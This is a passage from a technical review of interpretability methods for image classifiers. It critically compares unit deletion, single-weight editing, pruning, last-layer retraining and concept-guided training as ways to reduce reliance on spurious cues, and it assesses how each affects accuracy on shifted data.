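### A suspicious label doesn't make a unit harmful

The text experiment had a test set in which the cue was misleading. Without such a test set, it is hard to tell whether deleting a suspicious unit helps. Bai and colleagues used their labelling method, Describe-and-Dissect, to look for misleading cues in a ResNet-50 that sorts EuroSAT satellite images into ten kinds of land cover, such as forest, river and residential area. They grouped the units in the network's last block by the most common words in the units' descriptions, and deleted each group.

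| Group deleted | Share of units in the block | Average accuracy | Classes reduced to 0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 95.26% | none |
| "Fishing" | 41.65% | 95.26% | none |
| "Pink" or "purple" | 29.74% | 24.33% | 6 of 10 |

The "fishing" group contains about 853 of the block's 2,048 units, yet deleting it did not change the accuracy of any class by even a hundredth of a point. This is odd, and a likely explanation is that these units output zero for all satellite images. If they were also inactive for the everyday photographs that Bai and colleagues mixed into the probing dataset, they would all have the same arbitrary "top" images, and so perhaps the same description. That would explain why a land-cover classifier appears to have so many "fishing" units. Bai and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but recording how often the units are active would show whether it is right.

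They describe "pink" and "purple" as misleading cues because these colours seem unrelated to the task. The results show only that the classifier needs those units. The accuracy figures come from ordinary EuroSAT images, where a misleading cue would still help, so they don't distinguish a harmful unit from a useful one with a poor label. The results also lack a comparison with deleting the same number of random units, and removing about 609 units at once could damage a network whatever those units detect. However, four classes kept some accuracy, and accuracy on annual crops was still 88.33%.

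Bai and colleagues did include random deletions in another experiment, on Tile2Vec, a network that learns from aerial photographs without class labels. In each layer, they deleted the units whose description no other unit shared, then trained a new classifier on the network's output to recognise 27 kinds of crop and land.

| Layer | Units deleted | Accuracy after deleting units with unshared descriptions | Accuracy after deleting random units |
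| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 71.63% | – |
| 1 | 23.44% | 71.07% | 69.30% |
| 2 | 50.00% | 71.54% | 68.96% |
| 3 | 26.95% | 71.75% | 70.13% |
| 4 | 58.98% | 72.04% | 69.95% |
| 5 | 56.45% | 71.76% | 70.99% |

Deleting units chosen by their descriptions hurt the network less than deleting random units, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. But the new classifier could make up for much of the damage, which explains why even random deletions did so little harm. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what the original classifier relied on.

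Labels are more useful for finding units to inspect. Hernandez and colleagues compared networks trained on the original ImageNet photographs with 12 trained on versions with blurred faces. They searched MILAN's descriptions for words such as "face" and "eyes", then inspected the units by hand. They found 213 face units in the networks trained on the originals and 142 in those trained on blurred faces. Some of the 142 seemed to respond mainly to female faces or to Asian faces. Blurring therefore didn't prevent networks from forming such units, though the classifiers may not rely on them.

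### Finding critical units without names

Researchers can also look for units that matter to particular groups of images, without identifying what the units detect. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to Waterbirds, the dataset in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. The researchers suspected that a network learns the majority groups with all its units but memorises the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, in a few "critical" units.

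For each group j and unit i, they measured how strongly the training error depends on the unit's weights z_i,

v(i, j) = ∂L(f(θ, D_j)) / ∂z_i,

where D_j contains the training images of group j, f is the network with weights θ, and L is the classification error. They then set the units with the largest gradients to zero. In another version, they chose the units with the largest weights, which doesn't require group labels.

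Zeroing up to three units in a ResNet-50 changed training accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points in the minority groups and by at most 2.2 points in the majority groups. However, the minority groups are small. Removing the three units with the largest weights changed accuracy on waterbirds on land by 10.7 points, which is six of 56 photographs.

The word "memorise" is also too strong. The network correctly classified only 47.8% of the training images of landbirds on water and 69.6% of those of waterbirds on land. A network that had memorised these images would get nearly all of them right. Accuracy was somewhat lower on new images of the same kinds, at 35.7% and 57.0%, so memorisation may explain part of the problem. But most of the error was already present on the training images.

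Deleting the critical units is no remedy, because it lowers training accuracy on the minority groups and hardly changes their test accuracy. You and colleagues instead use deletion as part of a retraining method. At the start of each pass through the data, they copy the network and set the top 0.01% of the copy's units to zero, which is about three units in a ResNet-50. They show the original and the copy two differently cropped or rotated versions of each image, and train the original to reduce

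L = −log [exp(sim(r, r_p)/τ) / Σ_k exp(sim(r, r_k)/τ)] + λ‖ŷ − y‖².

Here r is the original network's description of the image, r_p is the damaged copy's description of the same image, and the r_k are the descriptions used for comparison. Sim measures similarity, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar from dissimilar descriptions. The last term penalises wrong answers. To keep the loss low, the network must represent an image similarly with and without the critical units, so it should learn to spread the evidence for rare images over more units.

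The researchers tested this on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and the misleading cue is gender, because blond men make up only about 1% of the training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | Retrained, critical units chosen by gradient | Retrained, critical units chosen by weight |
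| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 64.0% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 47.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| ViT-Small (a transformer), Waterbirds | 52.7% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
| ViT-Small, CelebA | 47.2% | 56.7% | 52.8% |

These gains are large, but it isn't clear that removing the critical units contributed to them. The comparisons don't include a run in which the copy lost random units, or one in which it lost no units. With only about three units missing, the copy is almost identical to the original, so training the network to represent two versions of an image similarly could account for much of the improvement.

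The results also depend heavily on the settings. On Waterbirds, the version that chooses units by weight reached 80.9% when retraining began after 40 passes through the data, but 65.9% when it began after 30. Retraining for 10 passes instead of 20 gave 55.0%, which is worse than no retraining. The researchers used worst-group accuracy on validation images to choose among the networks saved during training, so the method needs group labels for those images, though not for the training images.

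### Changing one weight

A gentler alternative to deleting a unit is to change how much it counts towards a class. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change a single weight per class in the last layer. Their method treats the cue as if it were a class of its own:

1. Copy the network, freeze everything except the last layer, and train that layer to recognise the cue, for example to distinguish water from land.
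2. Score each connection in the copy's last layer by how much it contributes to recognising the cue.
3. Change the weight of the highest-scoring connection in the original network.

The score of a connection e for a class c is

score(e, c) = [H(G) / H(A)] · G_c(e) · A_c(e).

A_c(e) is the total activation associated with the connection over images of the class, and G_c(e) is the total size of its error gradients. H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the totals are spread over the classes. The score is high when the activation is concentrated in a few classes, which should reduce the damage to the others.

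If w contains all the weights leading to a class score and w_j is the one to change, the full edit is

w_j′ = −(‖w‖² − w_j² + 1) / w_j.

This formula makes the new decision boundary perpendicular to the old one while changing only one weight. The new weight is r·w_j′ + (1 − r)·w_j, where r, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the edit.

The edit can reverse a unit's influence as well as remove it. Suppose a class score has three weights, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the method chooses the first. The full edit changes it to −(0.02 + 1)/0.2 = −5.1. Even at r = 0.13, the new weight is −0.49, so the unit counts against the class more strongly than it used to count in favour. The best setting for Waterbirds was 13, presumably 13%, and at this strength the formula reverses the sign of any weight smaller than about 0.39. Most weights in the last layer of a ResNet-50 are probably well below that.

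The reported gains are large. In a ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA. On MetaShift, where a classifier must tell cats from dogs against unfamiliar backgrounds, it rose from 62.1% to 78.3%. A transformer that was already fairly robust on Waterbirds improved from 89.3% to 93.6%, while its average accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

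Hakemi and colleagues' claim that their method needs no group labels is only partly true, because someone has to name the cue and supply images labelled with it. For CelebA, they used gender labels for all 202,599 photographs. They also increase r until average accuracy falls or a different group has the lowest accuracy, which requires knowing the accuracy of each group. They don't say which images they used to choose r. If they used the test images, the results are somewhat too favourable.

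### Pruning half of the weights

*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) presents PRUSC, a method that can be used without group labels or knowing what the misleading cue is. PRUSC assumes that images with the same cue lie close together in the network's last hidden layer, even when they belong to different classes. It looks for a smaller network within the trained one that no longer groups images by cue.

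First, the method sorts the training images into eight clusters according to their activations. If at least 90% of a cluster belongs to one class, the few images from other classes are probably exceptions, such as a blond man among dark-haired men. The method collects these exceptions and adds other images until each class has the same number. The resulting set is usually about a tenth of the training data.

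Next, it freezes the weights and learns which of them to keep, by minimising

L = L_CE + α Σ π_i + β L_con.

The first term is the usual classification error. The second favours a small network, since π_i controls the probability of keeping weight i. The third brings together images of the same class from different clusters and pushes apart images from the same cluster. About half of the weights remain, and a short round of ordinary training on the selected images then adjusts them.

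The clusters are only weak evidence for the assumption behind the method. In CelebA, eight clusters matched gender with 97.3% purity and hair colour with 97.0%. Gender and hair colour are closely linked in the training images, so clusters that match one will largely match the other.

Le and colleagues also tested PRUSC on photographs of skin lesions, where the cue is a coloured patch on the skin. Nearly half of the benign cases in the training set have such patches and none of the malignant cases do, so a classifier may learn that a patch means no cancer. For the test, the researchers digitally added patches to malignant cases.

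| Dataset | Ordinary training | PRUSC | Last layer retrained on the same selected images | Last layer retrained with group labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 82.5% | 75.5% | 91.5% |
| CelebA | 49.7% | 89.7% | 67.7% | 88.3% |
| Skin lesions | 34.4% | 75.1% | 48.8% | 77.7% |

(The figures are worst-group accuracies for a ResNet-50. For the last column of the skin-lesion row, the researchers had to create malignant cases with patches for retraining too.)

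PRUSC does better than retraining only the last layer on the same images, by 7 points on Waterbirds, 22 on CelebA and 26 on skin lesions, so selecting better images doesn't explain the whole gain. Some of this advantage may come from PRUSC's final round of training, which adjusts all the remaining weights. Le and colleagues report that this round improves performance. PRUSC removes individual weights rather than whole units, so it doesn't produce a list of harmful units that a person could inspect.

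### Is it enough to retrain the last layer?

The last column of the table above is for deep feature reweighting (DFR), introduced by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson. DFR keeps all the units of a trained network and refits only the last layer, using a small set of images in which every combination of class and cue is equally common. Water no longer predicts a waterbird in such a set, so the new weights should favour units that respond to the bird. According to Hakemi and colleagues, DFR's inventors found that networks trained in the usual way already learn the relevant features but rely on them too little.

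DFR is a natural baseline for unit deletion because it is simple and uses the same units. The next table compares it with the three methods above, using the better of the two versions of the critical-units method for each dataset.

| Method and source of the figures | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, with the method | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, with the method |
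| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical units, You and colleagues | For validation images | 64.0% | 80.9% | 47.0% | 57.8% |
| Single-weight editing, Hakemi and colleagues | To set the strength, plus images labelled with the cue | 75.3% | 93.2% | 48.8% | 84.9% |
| PRUSC, Le and colleagues | None | 74.9% | 82.5% | 49.7% | 89.7% |
| DFR, Hakemi and colleagues | For a small balanced set | 75.3% | 92.9% | 48.8% | 88.3% |
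| DFR, Le and colleagues | For a small balanced set | 74.9% | 91.5% | 49.7% | 88.3% |

Comparisons between papers need some caution, since ordinary training of the same kind of network on Waterbirds gave 64.0% in one paper and about 75% in the other two. The network in which You and colleagues first looked for critical units scored only 35.7% on its worst group. Choices unrelated to a method, such as when to stop training, can therefore affect the score as much as the method does.

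None of the three methods clearly beats retraining the last layer (DFR). Single-weight editing scores 0.3 points higher than DFR on Waterbirds and 5.5 points higher on MetaShift, but 3.4 points lower on CelebA. PRUSC scores 9 points lower than DFR on Waterbirds and 1.4 points higher on CelebA. The critical-units method scores much lower than DFR on both. In the results that Le and colleagues collected, several other methods that use group labels only for validation images also reach about 90% on Waterbirds. These methods don't depend on finding particular units.

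Information about the cue seems to matter more than which part of the network is changed. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer with group labels raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 91.5%. The same retraining on images that PRUSC had selected without group labels raised it only to 75.5%. PRUSC is therefore most useful when the cue is unknown. If the cue is known, the first thing to try is labelling a small set of images and retraining the last layer.

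Nobody seems to have compared deleting text units with DFR. Deletion recovered at most 44% of the lost accuracy in that experiment, so a simple baseline could do much better.

### Why deletion leaves part of the cue behind

Polysemantic units make it hard to delete only the cue. Hernandez and colleagues show one in the last block of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which MILAN describes as responding to "animals, vehicles, and vases". Its connections to the output layer strongly favour amphibians, hermit crabs and jeeps. When the researchers pasted a military vehicle into a photograph, the network classified the image as "amphibian". Deleting the unit might prevent that mistake but would also remove evidence the network uses to recognise jeeps.

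A small calculation shows why retraining can succeed where deletion fails. Suppose b is the evidence in an image for a waterbird's body and s is the evidence for water. Unit 1 responds to both and outputs b + s, while unit 2 responds only to water and outputs s. The classifier adds them up:

score = (b + s) + s = b + 2s.

Deleting the water unit leaves b + s, so half of the cue's influence remains. Deleting both units removes the cue and the bird. But if retraining changes the weight of unit 2 from 1 to −1, the score becomes

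(b + s) − s = b,

and the classifier relies only on the bird. It needs the water unit to do this, because that unit cancels the water signal in the other one. This is probably also how changing one weight can have such a large effect, since the formula of Hakemi and colleagues usually reverses the weight's sign.

Retraining the last layer has limits too. If unit 1 were the only unit that responded to either the bird or the water, any weight on it would scale both responses by the same amount, so separating them would require changing the earlier layers.

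Hakemi and colleagues had a similar problem with handwritten digits. They trained a network to tell even digits from odd ones, then tried to remove what it had learned about one digit at a time by changing a single weight. This worked for every digit except 3. They suspect that 3 has no features of its own, because everything that identifies a 3 also appears in an 8. They also found that the misleading cue was harder to separate from other features in CelebA than in Waterbirds or MetaShift, and their method did worst compared with DFR on CelebA.

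Mixed units may explain why the text experiment gave its best result after only 13 deletions, although MILAN had labelled 300 units as responding to text. Many of the other 287 probably also help to recognise objects, so deleting them would lower accuracy overall. A researcher could check this by removing each text unit separately and measuring the change in accuracy on images with misleading text and on the same images without it. The units worth deleting are those whose removal raises accuracy on the first set without lowering it on the second.

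## Does training or editing guided by concepts improve accuracy on new data?

Deleting units can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue that someone has already found. But when a classifier trained on photographs is shown cartoons, nobody knows in advance which units will cause errors. Three methods, from 2021, 2024 and 2026, use units or concepts to improve a classifier more generally, and their papers report sizeable gains. However, the only method that relies on dissection labels was not tested on a new kind of image.

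Dissection guides a method if its concept labels determine what the researchers change, so that different labels would have led to a different classifier. If the researchers instead dissect the finished network to explain a gain in accuracy they already have, the dissection may suggest why the method works, but the gain is not evidence that the labels were useful.

### Training a network to activate more of its units

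Programmers measure how much of their code the tests have run, because a line that has never run may hide a bug. Neuron coverage is the equivalent measure for networks, the share of units that at least one input has activated. Tian, Li and colleagues (2021) turned this measure into a training method in *Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization*. They assume that units that stay inactive during training cause mistakes when a new kind of image activates them.

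This has a plausible mechanism. Training adjusts the weights leading out of a unit in proportion to the unit's activation. If the unit always outputs zero during training, those weights stay close to their initial values. When a cartoon later activates the unit, the unit adds arbitrary amounts to the class scores.

The method first rescales each unit's output a within its layer,

ã = (a − min) / (max − min),

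where min and max are the lowest and highest outputs in that layer. A unit counts as activated once ã exceeds a threshold, usually 0.005. At the start of each pass through the data, all units count as inactive, and the network trains to reduce

L_cov = classification error − λ Σ ã,

where the sum covers only the units that are still inactive. Training therefore pushes these units up, and each one drops out of the sum once an image has activated it.

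The threshold is just 0.5% of the layer's range, so coverage measures whether a unit fires at all, whereas network dissection uses only the unit's strongest activations. Like the selectivity penalty of Leavitt and Morcos, the coverage loss does not depend on which concept a unit detects.

Tian and colleagues combine coverage with a second idea. The network sees each training image in its original form and in an altered version, for example cropped or flipped, and the full loss is

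L = L_cov(original) + L_cov(altered) + β ‖∇L_cov(original) − ∇L_cov(altered)‖.

The last term is small when both versions would change the network's weights in the same way. The researchers take this as a sign that the network processes the two versions similarly.

Their main test uses PACS, a set of pictures of dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people in four styles. They trained a ResNet-18 on one style and tested it on the other three, so the test images come from a new distribution. The table shows average accuracy on the three unseen styles, and the bottom row averages the rows above it.

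| Trained on | Ordinary training | Coverage only | Gradient similarity only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | 42.5% | 43.6% | 47.3% | 49.0% |
| Art paintings | 69.9% | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.6% |
| Cartoons | 74.5% | 76.3% | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| Sketches | 42.8% | 45.6% | 45.4% | 53.1% |
| Average | 57.4% | 59.8% | 60.9% | 63.8% |

The full method gains 6.4 points on average. Coverage alone gains 2.4, and gradient similarity alone gains 3.5, even though it does not involve inactive units. Adding coverage to gradient similarity gains 7.7 points for the network trained on sketches, but only 0.4 to 1.7 for the other three networks.

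Another control is relevant to the assumption about inactive units. Tian and colleagues replaced the coverage loss, which favours many active units, with L1 regularisation, which favours few. The sketch-trained network then scored 46.1%. The interpretation depends on whether they kept the gradient-similarity term, which they don't make clear. If they did, L1 added 0.7 points, compared with 7.7 for coverage, which supports the assumption. If they didn't, the result should be compared with the 45.6% for coverage alone, and discouraging active units worked slightly better than encouraging them.

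On two other benchmarks, most of the improvement came from altering the training images. A network trained on 10,000 handwritten digits scored 49.3% on four other collections of digits. Adding copies with inverted brightness raised this to 69.4%, and the full method raised it to 73.4%. On the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, AugMix raised accuracy from 56.2% to 76.6%, and the full method raised it to 79.2%. The full method's gains over these fair baselines were only 4.0 and 2.6 points.

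The advantage over rival methods is small when the network can learn from several styles at once. Tian and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three PACS styles and tested it on the fourth. They report an average accuracy of 86.2%, compared with 85.2% for the best rivals, but their four results (95.4%, 82.3%, 82.3% and 82.1%) average 85.5%, so the lead is about 0.4 points instead of 1.0. On two similar collections, Office-Home and VLCS, the method led by 0.5 and 0.7 points.

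### What does unit 170 show?

Tian and colleagues used dissection only after training. They examined unit 170 in the third block of the sketch-trained ResNet-18, which stayed inactive during ordinary training on sketches. They chose six pictures of people, two from each of the other styles, that the ordinary network misclassified and the coverage-trained network got right. All six activated the unit, but the active regions had no recognisable theme in the ordinary network and fell on eyes in the coverage-trained one. The researchers conclude that a meaningless activation led the ordinary network to misclassify the pictures, while an eye detector helped the coverage-trained network recognise people.

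That fits their theory, but six pictures chosen because the method succeeded on them don't test it. The researchers give no IoU for the unit, so it may also fire on many things that aren't eyes. Even a perfect eye detector would only partly help identify a person, because four of the other six classes are animals, which also have eyes.

Tian and colleagues also don't report switching off the unit in either network. An easy and informative experiment would be to set to zero every unit in the ordinary network that no training sketch had activated. Accuracy on sketches should hardly change, and if the assumption is right, accuracy on photographs, paintings and cartoons should rise. They set the idea aside because earlier work found that pruning can harm performance in new domains, but they don't test this kind of pruning.

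*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) did run this kind of ablation on a different network, a ResNet-50. Its unit 39 responds mainly to cat eyes, and removing it mostly lowered accuracy on cats and their relatives. Unlike highlighted images, such a result connects a unit's label to the classifier's answers. For unit 170, dissection still only illustrates a gain that came from a loss function with no concepts in it.

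### Core concepts from a knowledge graph

In the method of Guan, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification*, dissection does guide the result. It relies on ConceptNet, a database that records how everyday concepts are related, to decide which concepts are essential to a scene. The researchers call these core concepts and define them in two ways:

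- The broad list contains every concept that ConceptNet relates to the scene and that also occurs in the dataset's images of it.
- The narrow list keeps only concepts that are common in those images, with a cut-off chosen so that no two scenes share the same list. It can include the scene's two most frequent concepts even if ConceptNet doesn't mention them.

Next, the researchers dissect the network separately for each image, using outlines that people have drawn on the image. This gives a list of the concepts that the units detected in that image, which the researchers compare with the core concepts.

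For a bedroom, the core concepts are bed, cabinet, armchair, floor, wall, nightstand and lamp. If a network's units match armchair, floor, wall, lamp and bookcase, they cover four of the seven core concepts, so the "consistency" score is 4/7, or 0.57. The "similarity" score divides the same four by the eight concepts that appear in either list, which gives 0.5. The "difference" score is 1/7, or 0.14, because one matched concept, bookcase, is not among the seven core concepts. No unit matches bed, which could explain why the network mistakes a bedroom for a utility room.

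Guan and colleagues try to improve a ResNet-18 in three ways:

1. They score each unit by how many core concepts it matches minus how many others it matches, then disable the 20 worst units for a scene. Accuracy rises by about 1.3%.
2. They retrain the network with an extra loss for failing to predict the core concepts. Accuracy rises by 3.27%.
3. They train a separate classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), on the three scores together with the network's hidden activations.

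The claim that core concepts improve performance "by over 26%" is based on the SVM's results. The table gives the SVM's accuracy with the narrow list, which was slightly higher than with the broad list.

| Dataset | Plain ResNet-18 | SVM with concept scores | Gain in points | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADE20k | 52.96% | 67.11% | 14.15 | 26.7% |
| Opensurfaces | 29.26% | 32.27% | 3.01 | 10.3% |

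The 26.7% is a relative gain on one dataset of scene photographs. Guan and colleagues report no test on images from a new source or in a new style, so the figure does not measure out-of-distribution generalisation.

It isn't a fair measure of improvement on familiar images either, because the SVM receives information that the ResNet-18 doesn't. Computing the concept scores for a test photograph requires the outlines that people drew on it. A unit can match "bed" only if an annotator has marked a bed, so the scores partly reveal what is in the room, whereas the ResNet-18 receives only the pixels. To use the method on a new photograph, someone would first have to outline its contents by hand or with a segmentation program.

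The researchers don't report two simple controls that would show where the 14 points come from. An SVM trained only on the hidden activations would measure the effect of replacing the final classifier, and one trained only on the list of annotated objects would measure how well the annotations alone predict the class.

The smaller gains are easier to relate to an ordinary classifier, but they also have problems. Guan and colleagues describe using the correct scene to choose the worst units for images that the network misclassified, then disabling those units. If the 1.3% gain comes only from those images, the procedure could not have made any correct answers wrong, and nobody could repeat it without knowing the answers. Retraining with the concept loss avoids this because it needs the extra labels only during training. But without a run using extra labels unrelated to the scene, it is hard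 to tell whether the choice of core concepts mattered or whether any additional training task would have helped.

### Steering a transformer towards concepts

The 2026 method does test on new kinds of images, but it doesn't act on units. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, adjust a vision transformer so that its relevance maps highlight the right parts of an image. A relevance map is a heatmap that divides the score for a class among the pixels of one image. The method has three steps:

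1. A language model proposes visible features for each class, such as "long beak" for a bird.
2. GroundedSAM, a program that outlines whatever a text prompt names, looks for each feature in 30 images of the class. The researchers discard features that it rarely finds or that cover too little of the image.
3. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights so that relevance moves into the outlined features and away from everything else. A further term keeps the network's classifications consistent with its earlier ones.

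This produced 1,852 features for 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Fine-tuning used 1,500 images, three from each of those classes. Concepts therefore guide the training, but the method does not use network dissection or label, mask or select any units.

The main alternative to this method is simpler guidance that outlines the whole object and ignores its parts. The researchers compared the two on the transformer ViT-B, and the table shows that comparison next to their main results for the same kind of network. Of the three test sets, ImageNet-A differs from the training images in difficulty, ObjectNet in setting and ImageNet-R in style.

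| Test images | Headline result | Comparison: before fine-tuning | Comparison: concept outlines | Comparison: whole-object outlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-A | 13.26% → 27.76% | 16.09% | 26.05% | 24.12% |
| ObjectNet | 33.26% → 54.28% | 35.12% | 42.29% | 41.70% |
| ImageNet-R | 30.26% → 48.47% | 33.81% | 36.69% | 35.95% |

The two sets of results don't agree. The headline gains are 18.2 points on ImageNet-R and 21.0 on ObjectNet, but the gains in the comparison are only 2.9 and 7.2. Chance differences between runs can't explain this, because the headline results are averages over five runs that differed by less than a point. The researchers say the setup was the same in both cases and don't comment on the discrepancy. They do say that the improvement is smaller on ImageNet-R than on photographs, which fits the comparison but not the headline figures.

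It is also odd that four quite different networks score within 0.4 points of one another on each of the three shifted test sets above, although their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images after fine-tuning ranges from 81.4% to 87.3%. Until someone reproduces the headline results, the smaller gains are the safer estimate. These gains are still worthwhile, and accuracy on ordinary images also rose by about a point.

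Whole-object outlines are a useful control because they mark where the object is without identifying any of its features. They produce 74% to 92% of the gain from concept outlines, so most of the benefit seems to come from training the network to ignore the background. Marking beaks and wings as well adds only 0.6 to 1.9 points.

Removing parts of the loss leads to a similar conclusion. Accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 24.1% to 19.1% without the penalty for relevance outside the concepts, but stayed at 24.1% without the reward for relevance inside them. On ImageNet-R, however, removing the reward lowered accuracy more than removing the penalty, so the concept regions do seem to matter for some kinds of image.

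The method also improves accuracy on the 500 classes not used in fine-tuning. Averaged over the four networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 8.0 points for those classes and by 7.3 for the classes fine-tuned with concepts. If the networks had mainly learned which features identify a particular bird, the fine-tuned classes should have improved more. They did on ImageNet-R, where accuracy rose by 4.5 points for the fine-tuned classes and by 2.5 for the others.

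The researchers don't report a run with deliberately wrong concepts, such as outlining a bird's feet when the label calls for its beak. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes this type of control for a different method, which corrects a model's concept values using labels for each image. With the right labels, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 87.1%. Shuffling which label went with which concept, while keeping the number of concepts per image and the overall frequencies the same, lowered it to 81.1%. On bird species the figures were 83.2% and 53.5%. The control shows that the meaning of the concepts mattered, although the test images weren't from a new distribution.

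### Choosing units first, then changing the images

The recent work closest to a test of dissection-guided editing chooses units for a class and then measures accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet. It studies circuits, small parts of a network that are supposed to be enough for one task, such as recognising crocodiles. A simple way to find a circuit is to keep the units that score highest, for example by activation, on images of the class. Swapping a few images can change the chosen units considerably, which suggests that some of them reflect which images happened to be collected.

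Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, therefore repeat the selection on many random subsets of the images. They keep a unit if its probability of being chosen is above a threshold τ, exclude it if its probability of being left out is above τ, and otherwise make no firm decision. If each image has a probability p of being dropped from a subset, a firm decision is guaranteed, with high confidence, to survive

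r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

changes to the collection, where the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, for example, r is 5. Adding, removing or replacing any five images would then leave the decision as it was.

For African crocodiles, the certified circuit kept a unit for teeth and dropped one for birds, which presumably appear in some of the crocodile photographs. The researchers tested circuits from two ResNets and a transformer on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and two other shifted datasets. Certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer units.

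Those figures are the best cases, and they compare circuits with other circuits, so they don't show that a certified circuit is more accurate than the full classifier. The ski-resort experiment also showed that a circuit for one class can't replace the classifier. Accuracy depends on which images are tested, because a circuit that always outputs "crocodile" would be right on every photograph of a crocodile. The results do suggest that unstable units are more likely to respond to cues that fail on new images, so they would be sensible candidates for deletion. The next step would be to remove them from the full network and measure accuracy on all the classes.

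*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) evaluates a whole classifier. It uses the features of a sparse autoencoder, instead of single units, to constrain how CLIP changes during fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model reached 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet and had the highest average accuracy on shifted images among the methods compared. But its lead over WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and uses no concepts, was 0.2 points.

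Researchers can also use concepts to find where a classifier fails before they change it. *ConceptScope* (2025) groups the images in ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, by the concepts they contain and compares the accuracy of 34 networks on each group. This method is useful in fields such as food or scene classification, which often lack a ready-made set of test images that differ systematically from the training images.

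Unit labels become less reliable in unfamiliar domains. All the labelling methods tested in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* did worse on a network trained on satellite images than on one trained on everyday scenes. Anyone using dissection to prepare a classifier for such images would first have to check the labels in that domain.

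## What if a concept is spread over many units?

Deleting a unit removes one concept cleanly only if the unit represents nothing else and no other unit represents the same concept. Polysemantic units represent several concepts, and many networks spread a concept over several units. Some researchers therefore look for concepts in weighted combinations of units and edit the combination instead of individual units. In the most direct comparison so far, editing combinations reduced reliance on misleading cues more than deleting units did, but the test used a transformer in which single units were probably a weak baseline.

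### Removing a direction instead of a unit

A direction is a list of weights, one for each unit in a layer. Suppose that snow in a photograph adds 2 to unit 1 and 1 to unit 2, while a dog adds 1 to unit 1 and 2 to unit 2. Snow then has the direction (2, 1) and dogs have the direction (1, 2). The next layer can recover both concepts from the activations u₁ and u₂:

snow = (2u₁ − u₂)/3 and dog = (2u₂ − u₁)/3.

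A dog in the snow activates both units at 3, and both readings are 1.

| Edit | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Snow reading | Dog reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete unit 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Delete unit 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Remove the snow direction | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Deleting either unit makes both readings wrong. The last edit multiplies the snow reading by the direction (2, 1) and subtracts the result from the activations, which leaves exactly the activations a dog without snow would produce.

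The edit is this clean only because two units can hold two independent concepts. Suppose a third concept, tree, adds 1 to each unit. A photograph of a tree alone now gives a snow reading of 1/3, so removing snow also removes part of the tree. Superposition means storing more concepts than there are units, in overlapping directions. It can work if few of the concepts appear at once.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that we should expect combinations of units to represent concepts, because a layer usually has far fewer units than the number of concepts needed to interpret a complex scene, so not every concept can have its own unit.

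### How many units does a concept need?

The 2017 rotation experiment showed that random mixtures of units match concepts worse than single units do. Fong and Vedaldi looked for the best mixture instead. For each Broden concept, they learned one weight per unit so that

M(x; w) = σ(Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k])

marks the pixels where the concept appears. A_k(x) is the activation map of unit k, and T_k is the unit's threshold from network dissection. The bracket is 1 where the unit exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and a pixel counts as showing the concept if this value is above ½. The researchers also learned weights for an easier task, detecting whether the concept appears anywhere in the image.

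For an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the table gives the share of concepts for which the mixture did at least as well as the best single unit. Fong and Vedaldi used separate images for learning and testing.

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting the concept in an image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

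The first row probably makes the mixtures look better than they are. A single unit's small mask limits its IoU for common concepts, while a mixture can combine many masks. This would explain why mixtures did up to four times as well as single units for colours, and why colours needed 128 of the 256 conv5 units to reach their best score. Materials and parts needed only 8, and objects 16. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN* (2023) uses the 16-unit version as one of its baselines.

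The detection task has no such limit. Accuracy levelled off at about 50 units for most kinds of concept and at about 15 for scenes. The single-unit baseline may be too weak here, because the researchers seem to have picked the unit with the largest weight in the full mixture rather than trying every unit separately.

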